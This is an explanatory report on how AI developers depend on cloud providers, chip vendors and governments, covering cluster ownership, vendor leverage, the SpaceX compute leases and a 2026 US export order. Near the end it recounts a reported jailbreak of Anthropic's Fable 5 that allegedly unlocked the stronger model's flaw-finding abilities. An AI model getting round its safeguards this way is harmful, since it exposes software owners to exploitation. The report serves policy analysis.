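GPT-4 is now an old model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4. By the same formula, that run would take two and a half years on 16,000 H100s and about 25 years on 5,000 A100s. A cluster of 100,000 GB300s could do it in about two months. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have repeated GPT-4's training in about eight hours, if one job could have used every chip.

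Small owners could also pool their chips over the internet, but Templar's model, the largest from 2026 that Observer describes, only came close to Llama 2 70B. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, that took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, about 4% of GPT-4's total. Contributors to Templar's run could join and leave partway, which makes pooling practical for people who don't fully control their machines. Another project attracted 330 contributors with consumer graphics cards, but its model had only 8.6 billion parameters.

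### DeepSeek's own cluster

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, shows how much a smaller owner can save through careful design. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 cluster of 10,000 A100s. Its designers chose A100s on ordinary expansion cards instead of Nvidia's complete servers, in which fast links connect all eight GPUs. Each of their servers cost 60% as much as Nvidia's and ran about 83% as fast in tests of basic arithmetic.

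They saved even more on the network. It carried both training and storage traffic and needed only 122 switches, while the Nvidia-based design they compared it with needed 1,320. They estimated that the servers and network together cost about half as much as that design. The cluster drew a little over 3 megawatts.

In return, DeepSeek had to write much of its own software, which took several dozen developers. One program used the servers' ordinary processors to add up the GPUs' results, so that the GPUs could keep working. When DeepSeek moved on to language models, it still had to add fast links between pairs of GPUs, and faults in those links then made up 43% of its recorded GPU errors. DeepSeek saved each job's progress about every five minutes and tested the servers every week. A small firm could buy similar hardware but would struggle to hire a team that could make it work this well.

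By the formula, the whole cluster could have completed GPT-4's training in about half a year at 40% utilization. But An and colleagues tested language models on at most 640 GPUs, so their results don't show that one job could have used all 10,000 efficiently.

DeepSeek's cluster was already running when the US restricted exports of A100s to China in 2022. The restriction prevented DeepSeek from simply ordering more, but the company could keep using the chips it had.

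DeepSeek later used newer chips. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, yet V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in DeepSeek's own tests. These figures cover one model's training, not the experiments that preceded it, and give little indication of how many chips DeepSeek had in total. An and colleagues were already considering a network for up to 32,768 GPUs.

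V3 shows that a small owner can match an older frontier model with much less computing than the original developer needed. Large developers can use the same efficiency improvements on far more chips, so the small owner won't necessarily catch up.

### Running and adapting existing models

A few used chips are enough to run a finished model, since it can fit on a single server. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 405 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Eight A100s with 80 gigabytes each provide 640 gigabytes, which leaves room for users' requests. The chips would cost roughly $80,000 to $150,000 used. One server can handle only a limited number of users at once, but the owner can add more as demand grows.

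Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, is also within reach. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* describes a Chinese company that wanted 128 H200s to train and fine-tune a 300-billion-parameter model. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100 but more memory. At 40% utilization, the 128 chips could fine-tune the model on a billion tokens in about 10 hours. Training it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 17 years, so the company presumably planned a much smaller run or a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

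Smaller models need even less hardware. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, saves memory by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Philpot considers a 40-gigabyte A100 suitable for fine-tuning models with 7 to 13 billion parameters this way.

A firm that builds its products on a published model could buy a few used servers and keep operating after a cloud cutoff. It would still depend on a larger developer to publish the next model, since its own servers would be far too slow to train a competitive one.

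## What an owner still depends on its vendors for

A developer that owns its accelerators still needs other companies to repair, update and eventually replace them. Any of these vendors could refuse, but a refusal would take effect much more slowly than a cloud cutoff because the installed machines keep running.

### Software and licences

An operating system needs a driver to use an Nvidia GPU, and most AI software also relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools and libraries for its chips. If Nvidia stopped supplying new versions, the installed ones would still work, but the owner would miss later speed improvements. After a few years, new AI software might no longer run on the owner's old version of CUDA. Even without a cutoff, Nvidia eventually stops supporting old chips. In August 2025 it released the first version of CUDA that doesn't support the V100, a chip from 2017.

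Nvidia's legal rights go further than its technical control. Its standard CUDA licence lets it end the agreement if the user breaks the terms, or if Nvidia decides to stop offering the software in a country. The user must then stop using CUDA and destroy its copies. But CUDA doesn't check whether the licence is still valid, so Nvidia would probably have to sue an owner that kept using it. A developer spending billions of dollars on chips would benefit from negotiating a licence that is harder to end.

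Some of Nvidia's other products do check for a valid licence. Its vGPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines, soon restricts performance if it can't find one. That could disrupt a cloud company within hours, but a developer that trains on whole GPUs doesn't need vGPU software.

Firmware, the software stored on the hardware itself, is harder to replace. Nvidia's GPUs accept only firmware with Nvidia's digital signature. This keeps attackers from installing altered versions, but it also means that owners can't fix flaws themselves. Without updates, a cluster would become less secure over months, or within days if someone discovered a serious flaw. An owner that serves outside customers would be more exposed than one that only trains models on an isolated network.

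### Parts, network and cooling

Under a warranty or support contract, a server maker must replace failed parts for a fixed period, often three to five years. If it broke the contract, the owner could sue for its losses but might wait years for a judgment. A government order to stop replacing parts would give the server maker a good defense.

Export rules can cover repairs as well as sales. The Match Act, a US bill on chipmaking equipment, would originally have barred companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing certain machines they had already sold to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that lawmakers softened the bill to require US permission for this servicing instead. A similar rule for accelerators could leave an owner abroad with working machines that its vendor couldn't legally repair.

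An owner can reduce its dependence on network vendors by designing the cluster around Ethernet, because several companies sell Ethernet switches, while Nvidia is practically the only supplier of fast InfiniBand equipment. Even in an Ethernet cluster, the 72 GPUs inside each GB300 rack communicate through Nvidia switches. Cables and optical parts fail often, but an owner can stock spares fairly cheaply.

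Cooling faults cause trouble fastest. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago stopped trading on the CME derivatives exchange for about ten hours. But a vendor doesn't cause such a failure by canceling its service visits, and the owner may not need a technician until a pump or chiller breaks. Other contractors can usually do the work. The risk would be greater with equipment that its maker can control remotely, so an owner should ask about remote control before buying.

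The next generation of chips gives a vendor more leverage than any of these services does. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join Nvidia's tracking system to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to new chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia used that access to learn more about the chips these companies already had.

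The times in the table are estimates for a cluster that is running normally when the vendor stops helping.

| Dependency | What the vendor could withhold | Contract or law | When the owner would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and libraries | New versions | Software licence, export rules | 1 to 3 years |
| Licences | The right to use software | Licence or subscription | Hours if the software checks, otherwise after a lawsuit |
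| Firmware and security | Fixes for flaws | Support contract, export rules | Months, or days after a serious flaw |
| Parts and repairs | Spare GPUs, boards and technicians | Warranty, support contract, export rules | Months |
| Network equipment | Switches, optical parts and updates | Purchase and support contracts | Months |
| Cooling service | Pumps, parts and technicians | Service contract | Months, or hours if a critical part fails |
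| Next generation of chips | New accelerators | Purchase agreement, export rules | 1 to 2 years |

### How fast a fleet shrinks without replacements

If a share f of the chips fails each year and the owner can't replace any, the share still running after n years is (1 − f)ⁿ. Philpot estimated f at 9% a year from Meta's Llama 3 training run. The low end of IBM's range for hardware failures, 2% a month, compounds to a higher estimate of about 22% a year.

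| Time without replacements | 9% a year | 22% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 91% | 78% |
| 2 years | 83% | 62% |
| 3 years | 75% | 48% |

Of 100,000 GB300s, between 48,000 and 75,000 would still work after three years. The two failure rates behind this range probably overstate permanent losses, because they include some failures that needed only a restart or a small repair. IBM's figure also covers parts other than GPUs. But chips may fail more often as they age.

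The owner would have to make good use of its remaining parts. At a 9% failure rate, 75% of the GPUs would still work after three years. But each compute tray holds four GPUs, and if one failure put the whole tray out of use, only 32% of the fleet would be left. An owner that could keep the other three GPUs working, or move parts between trays, would stay much closer to 75%.

It could also buy spares in advance. Replacing 9% of the GPUs each year would take about 9,000 spares, which would cost roughly $410 million, or 5% of what the cluster cost to build. A large developer could protect itself cheaply this way, provided it buys the spares before the vendor stops selling to it.

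The full cluster could train a model like Grok 4 in about two months, and after three years without replacements it could still do so in three to four months. But training Grok 4 took 25 times as much computing as training GPT-4, which came out a little over two years earlier. If the largest training runs kept growing at that rate, they would be about 60 times as large after three years. An owner that couldn't get new chips would therefore fall behind much more because its competitors had them than because its own chips broke.

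### Whether a vendor can switch off a chip it has sold

A vendor could disable a chip remotely only if it had built that ability into the chip's hardware or firmware. The chip could then shut down either when it received a command over a network or when it stopped receiving regular authorization to run.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied this in early August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). His post on Nvidia's blog, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, states that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill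 switches and backdoors".

Nvidia's denial is probably true, since nobody has publicly demonstrated such a switch and Nvidia would risk losing customers around the world if someone found one. But outsiders can't fully check the denial because much of Nvidia's firmware is secret.

Nvidia offers a program called Fleet Intelligence, which owners can install to report each GPU's condition, settings and errors. Nvidia says the program is read-only and cannot change how the GPUs work, and it publishes the code so that customers can inspect it.

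A future firmware update could in principle add a way to disable chips, and the owner would have to trust Nvidia's signature on it. But the owner decides when to install an update and can test it on a few machines first. Nvidia therefore seems unable to cut off a careful owner the way a cloud provider can cut off a customer in minutes.

### Location checks and licences built into chips

Some researchers and lawmakers want chips to prove where they are, mainly to catch smuggling. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is within about 60 miles of the server.

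Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centers just across the strait. It also doesn't show who is using the chip or for what.

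On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify where their chips are, but gave no start date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is probably no more than 2% of the computing capacity Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also checks some customers' sites in person after delivery.

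An on-chip licence would be a much stronger control. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that a secure part of the chip could check for a valid operating licence and block the chip if it found none. Whoever issued the licences could then stop an owned cluster by declining to renew them. Owning a cluster would no longer protect a developer from a cutoff, but the government or vendor would control the cutoff instead of a cloud provider.

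Supporters of location checks point to the scale of smuggling. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. A smuggler may ship anything from a handful of GPUs to 10,000, and the US export agency has too few people to inspect them all. If the agency could verify locations remotely, it might also approve larger shipments to allies. Another argument for on-chip licences is that a government could use them to stop dangerous AI work even when no cloud provider was involved.

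Nvidia argues that any built-in control gives attackers a single target. Its example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the messages. Researchers found flaws that allowed tampering, and people trusted the system less because the government had access. Nvidia adds that hospitals and air-traffic radar use its GPUs, so an attacker who stole the means to shut the chips down could do harm far beyond AI. Foreign buyers might also avoid American chips if a US agency could disable them.

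These objections are strong against on-chip licences, because one mistake or stolen key could stop many clusters at once, but weaker against location checks, which don't need the ability to turn anything off. Nvidia now plans to require such checks from some customers. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but according to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told a congressman it was technically doable.

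### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks or something similar. The bill that House members introduced in May 2025, which AGORA's database of AI legislation reproduces as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), directed the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

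Later versions of the bill appear to give companies more choice of method. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists location trackers, on-site audits and legal attestations as possible mechanisms in the committee's bill. The office expected the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of only ten more full-time employees. Eastland describes the latest version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

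By 11 November 2026, the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defense act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last senior lawmaker to agree to put it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the whole package for the bill to become law, but Congress has passed a defense act every year for half a century.

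The Act would have little effect on a developer with chips in the United States, because it covers only exported chips, but its long-term effect could be larger. The original text also ordered a study, within a year, of further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The study would have to consider whether these mechanisms might create new vulnerabilities. If the final law keeps this part and takes effect in December 2026, the government could require such mechanisms on exported chips by the end of 2029. Vendors might then build them into every chip to avoid making a separate version for the US market.

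### Designing your own chips

A developer that designs its own accelerator no longer needs Nvidia's drivers, licences or signed firmware. Google has gone furthest, writing the software for its TPUs and deciding how long to support each generation. But it still needs a design partner, a manufacturer and memory suppliers.

| | Nvidia GPUs | The developer's own chip |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and firmware | Nvidia | Developer |
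| Chip design | Nvidia | Developer, usually with a partner such as Broadcom |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, through Nvidia | TSMC, directly or through the partner |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron |
| Spare chips | Nvidia, server makers, resale market | Only what the developer has had made |

The last row is an easily overlooked disadvantage of custom chips. If Nvidia refuses to help, an owner of H100s can look for replacements on the resale market. But nobody else has spares for a chip that a developer designed for its own use, so the developer has to order enough spares while TSMC is still making that model.

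A good chip design is of little use without a manufacturer, as the case of Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, shows. Huawei designed its own phone and AI chips, and TSMC made them. After the US tightened its export rules in May 2020, TSMC stopped accepting new orders from Huawei and ended shipments that September. Huawei's existing chips kept working, but the company had to rely on its stock and look for a manufacturer in China, which would be less advanced than TSMC.

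OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators it was designing with Broadcom, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. Since OpenAI also buys from Nvidia and AMD, this would make it less dependent on any one chip vendor. But Broadcom would also supply the network equipment, so OpenAI would rely on it for more than one part of the cluster. Some of the chips will go into partners' data centers, where a partner that controls the building and the system software can cut OpenAI off no matter who designed the chips.

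Anthropic announced its own chip team in August 2026. Even if the team worked as quickly as Google did on its first TPU, which couldn't train models, Anthropic wouldn't have a chip until November 2027. One that can train a frontier model will probably take longer, and Anthropic would then need some of TSMC's scarce production capacity. Until then, its ability to run models on several vendors' chips is its main protection against losing any one vendor.

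## Owners that rent out their clusters and owners that rent more

SpaceX owns Colossus, so no cloud provider can cut off its access there. In 2026, SpaceX began renting large parts of its clusters to other AI developers, and it can now cut off its customers at Colossus. One of these customers is Google, which owns far more computing capacity than SpaceX. Meta also has a huge fleet of its own and rents more. A cutoff could affect the machines that Google and Meta rent, but not the ones they own.

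### What SpaceX rents out

SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in Colossus 1 and 2, with a lower fee for the first two months. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026). Fortune (2026) put the capacity at roughly 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. More than 220,000 of these made up all of Colossus 1. The rest were in Colossus 2, where Anthropic planned to use GB200s, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026).

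By October the companies had made the deal much larger. Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which puts the commitment at "up to $120.5 billion" over terms that run into 2029. The fee will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

Google signed a contract with SpaceX in June. It covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, as well as processors and memory, according to SpaceX's description, which the newsletter robonomics reproduces in *SpaceX*. Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* reports that if SpaceX missed a 30 September delivery date, Google could leave or take fewer GPUs for a proportionally lower fee.

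The smallest of the three customers is Reflection AI, a startup that two former Google DeepMind researchers founded to build open-source models. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) gives its fee and term, and Quartz (2026) reports the exit clause.

| Customer | Chips | Full monthly fee | Longest term | When SpaceX could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs under the May terms | $1.25 billion at first, $3.1 billion from about December 2026 | Into 2029 | From late April and late June 2027 |
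| Google | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs | $920 million from October 2026 | June 2029 | From about the start of April 2027 |
| Reflection AI | GB300s in Colossus 2 | $150 million from July 2026 | End of 2029 | 90 days after giving notice |

Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU, while Anthropic's May terms came to about $3,800. Newer chips probably explain part of the gap, since most of Anthropic's were then the older ones in Colossus 1. But even if all of Google's are GB300s, the roughly $100,000 a year it pays for each is about five times the full cost of owning and running one, which is about $19,000 a year in Epoch AI's model. At Google's price, SpaceX would recover the cost of a GB300 and its share of the building in about ten months.

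Musk told an investment conference in November that SpaceX was earning $50 billion a year on a $35 billion investment, according to ifeng's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). The three contracts add up to $50 billion a year. The $35 billion is Musk's own figure, but the fee Google pays makes it more plausible.

SpaceX had spare capacity partly because Grok has relatively few users and partly because of trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other sites. At first, it kept most of Colossus 2 for itself. robonomics estimated that customers had effectively leased about 40% of the 550,000 GPUs there, roughly the total of Google's GPUs and Anthropic's original share. Anthropic's fee has since more than doubled, so SpaceX may now be renting out more of its newest chips than it uses.

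### How long the Anthropic deal lasts

On 28 May, eight days after SpaceX published its prospectus, Musk wrote on X that the company "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years". NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) reports that he called the deal a 180-day lease, which either side could end on 90 days' notice after that. Payments through May 2029 would have totaled nearly $45 billion. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* argues that investors who had read only the prospectus would wrongly assume a multi-year contract.

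The two descriptions are easier to reconcile than Barchart suggests. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* explains that an initial period of three months, followed by 90 days' notice, makes a minimum of about six months. The deal therefore lasts at least 180 days and ends by May 2029 at the latest. Google's contract works the same way, with the full fee starting in October and either side able to give notice after 31 December. SpaceX had also told investors about the 90-day notice, so a careful reader would have known that the $45 billion wasn't guaranteed.

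The October terms postponed the earliest exit. The periods in which neither side can cancel now end in January and March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), which calculates that the contracts could end from late April and late June. If both sides gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion from December until the end of June, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion.

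Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but added that if computing became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point". So far, SpaceX has instead rented Anthropic more computing.

On 11 November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X, claiming that the SpaceX contract wouldn't continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the reverse, according to Infobae, which found no report that either company had given notice. Mid-2027 is also the earliest that the last of the contracts could end, so whoever wrote the summary may have mistaken the earliest exit for a plan to leave.

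### The reported "humanity clause"

Some press reports describe another way for SpaceX to take the capacity back. According to NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026), the contract "allegedly" includes a "Humanity Clause", under which SpaceX "reportedly" may reclaim the machines if Claude "engages in actions that harm humanity". The article gives no source for the clause. It quotes a post in which Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic and that no one "set off my evil detector", which explains why he was willing to make the deal but doesn't give SpaceX a right to end it.

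The termination terms that SpaceX and Anthropic have described to investors require only notice, whatever Claude does. It therefore remains unconfirmed whether the clause exists, who would decide that Claude had harmed humanity, and how quickly SpaceX could act. NDTV's conclusion that Musk could evict Anthropic "in a heartbeat" goes well beyond this evidence. Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can terminate without giving a reason, so the clause would matter only if it let SpaceX skip the 90 days' notice.

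### An owner's power over a rival

SpaceX trains Grok, which competes with Claude. If SpaceX ended Anthropic's lease, it would gain chips for Grok and take them from a stronger rival. xAI built Colossus for speed, but owning the cluster also lets the company cut off competitors that rent it.

Anthropic would have 90 days to replace the machines. That is probably too short to build a cluster, since even Colossus 1 took 122 days. Anthropic would have to find other capacity to rent or move the work to capacity it already has at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It could use almost any capacity it found, because its software can spread work across four companies' chips, according to UA.News. Customers would probably still notice the loss, because Anthropic used the SpaceX capacity to double the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for paying customers, and it might have to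 lower them again.

The notice period is a promise that nothing technical enforces. SpaceX runs the machines, so it could end Anthropic's access within minutes and leave Anthropic to sue. Under the Google contract, the customer keeps ownership of its models and data, but that doesn't guarantee immediate access to them.

A cutoff would also cost SpaceX a large share of its revenue. Anthropic provided about 34.5% of that revenue in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by IBTimes UK. *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*, a German article on SpaceX's shares, reports that the Evercore ISI analyst Kutgun Maral calculated that the full fee of $9.3 billion a quarter would equal 25% to 28% of the revenue SpaceX forecasts for early 2027. The article also reports that he sees no near-term risk to this income, because Anthropic is short of computing and has plenty of cash. SpaceX's reliance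 on the income protects Anthropic as long as SpaceX can't easily find another tenant. In a computing shortage, SpaceX could easily find one, and would lose only a few weeks or months of rent.

### Using the notice clause to raise the price

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast in November that SpaceX could profit from the clause without evicting anyone. If data center capacity became scarce, SpaceX could end the contract and offer a new one at two to three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. According to ifeng, he reasoned that newly elected Democratic governors might remove tax breaks for data centers and slow their construction.

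Musk answered that the clause works both ways. If computing became plentiful and cheap, Anthropic could leave and SpaceX's revenue would fall. He is right about the contract, but the two risks aren't equally likely in 2027. Chips and grid connections will probably stay scarce for the next year or so, which favors SpaceX.

Paying two to three times as much for the whole contract still seems unrealistic. It would cost Anthropic $6.2 billion to $9.3 billion a month, and the company's entire revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. Anthropic could pay from its cash for a while, but it would do better to give up the least valuable part of the capacity. A smaller increase is quite plausible. H100 rents rose 38% in the five months to March 2026, and a similar rise would cost Anthropic an extra $1.2 billion a month. SpaceX could make the same demand of Google and Reflection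 AI.

Anthropic's best defense is computing capacity from other providers. ifeng points out that if Amazon, Google and Microsoft deliver that capacity sooner than expected while other construction slows, Anthropic would be the one able to renegotiate or leave.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Those three companies have mixed interests too. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the three are at once its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries Reuters' reporting, also quotes Anthropic's warning that suppliers could leave its computing "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

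Termination looks the least likely of the three. Anthropic has committed at least $111.1 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $31.4 billion to Microsoft by May 2033. If it uses less than it promised, it must pay Google the difference, and Amazon's terms are similar. A provider that cut Anthropic off without good cause would put that income at risk and reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic, since all three have invested in the company. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes that Microsoft, which built much of its AI strategy around OpenAI, now also earns money from OpenAI's main rival.

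A provider has more reason to limit supply than to end it. When chips are scarce, Google has to decide whether the next batch goes to its own Gemini models or to Anthropic. It could favor Gemini by delivering new capacity late or offering less of it at renewal, possibly without breaking any contract. Anthropic would find such favoritism hard to prove because power and construction delays are common. Long commitments protect Anthropic only partly, because they cover capacity it has already ordered and its demand keeps growing. This is one reason it has begun to lease chips and data centers of its own.

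### Why Google and Meta rent

Google called the SpaceX deal bridge capacity to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, according to The Next Web. It already had customers waiting and couldn't get enough of its own machines running in time. If all 110,000 GPUs are GB300s, they match the computing power of about 13 full pods of Google's Ironwood TPUs. Google can return the GPUs on short notice once its own sites are ready, which may help explain why it accepted such a high price. If SpaceX withdrew them before then, some business customers might face limits or delays, but Google could keep training Gemini on its own TPUs.

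Meta's contracts run longer. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta had agreed to pay Google more than $10 billion for cloud services over six years. CoreWeave disclosed in September that Meta would pay it up to $14.2 billion through 2031. In November, Nebius, another neocloud, announced a five-year contract with Meta worth about $3 billion and said that only its available capacity had limited the size of the deal. Meta was also among the largest lessees of US data center space in the third quarter of 2025, according to TD Cowen figures in WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025).

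Meta's three cloud contracts average about $4.5 billion a year. At $3 to $5 an hour for each GPU, that would rent roughly 100,000 to 170,000 GPUs. Zuckerberg had said that Meta would own more than 1.3 million by the end of 2025, so a cutoff by all three providers would take away about 7% to 12% of the GPUs it owns and rents. Meta would lose a somewhat larger share of its computing power, because the rented chips are probably newer than average. Contracts signed since then would raise these shares, and new Meta-owned clusters, such as Prometheus, would lower them.

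Jobs on the rented machines would stop, but Meta could move the most important ones to its own clusters and postpone experiments there. A large training run would be harder to move, because Meta would have to free a whole cluster for it and adapt the software to different chips. The systems that select posts and advertisements presumably run mostly on machines Meta owns, so Meta would keep most of its revenue. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, would start to fall as soon as it lost the machines that serve its customers.

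Meta accepts this risk because neoclouds already have powered buildings and chip allotments from Nvidia, which it would otherwise have to wait for. Renting also lets Meta add capacity without committing to buildings for 20 years, although a contract through 2031 covers most of the chips' useful life. The providers depend heavily on Meta in return. CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 was about $1.9 billion, less than Meta now pays it in an average year.

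## Legal powers to halt AI work at privately owned data centers

A developer that owns its cluster must still obey the government of the country where it operates. No US law explicitly lets an official halt AI work, so the government has to apply laws that Congress wrote for exports, wartime production, foreign threats or pollution. In June 2026 the government used an export order against Anthropic, which withdrew its two most advanced models from every customer within five hours.

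### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. A US company told senior officials that researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos's abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and main cloud providers.

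The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using either model without a licence. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable a test message every minute, got his last answer at 9:57 p.m. and an error message at 9:59. Anthropic's other models kept running.

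Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed its rationale. Anthropic said the government gave it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government didn't publish its evidence at the time, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

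On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on that model. On 30 June he withdrew the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He had imposed them 18 days earlier, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

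Anthropic had agreed to find and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* adds that the company promised new filters for cybersecurity requests and early access for government testers. The government's order had covered only two models, but these commitments gave it some influence over later ones.

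Gold reports that during the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, and OpenAI did so, apparently without receiving any order. The request probably carried more weight than it would have a month earlier, because of what had happened to Anthropic.

### The legal basis for the order

The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs an export licence for something other companies may do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department doesn't have to publish the letter or hold a hearing first, so it can act within hours.

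Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter raised this risk for countries such as China and Russia.

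Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, though it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally wasn't one. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

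Legion, an Anthropic customer and startup that builds software for lawsuits, sued the government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond what the export-control and emergency-powers laws allow (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The government lifted the restrictions a week later, apparently before any court had ruled, so the legal theory remains untested. Another developer could challenge it, but would probably obey first, because a wilful violation of the export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

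The order applied to Anthropic as the company that released the models and restricted who could use them, so it did not matter who owned the computers. No cloud provider had to close an account or switch off a server. Anthropic would have faced the same choice that evening even if it had owned every chip that ran Fable. Because Americans could still legally use both models, a system for checking users' nationality would have helped Anthropic more than having its own data center.

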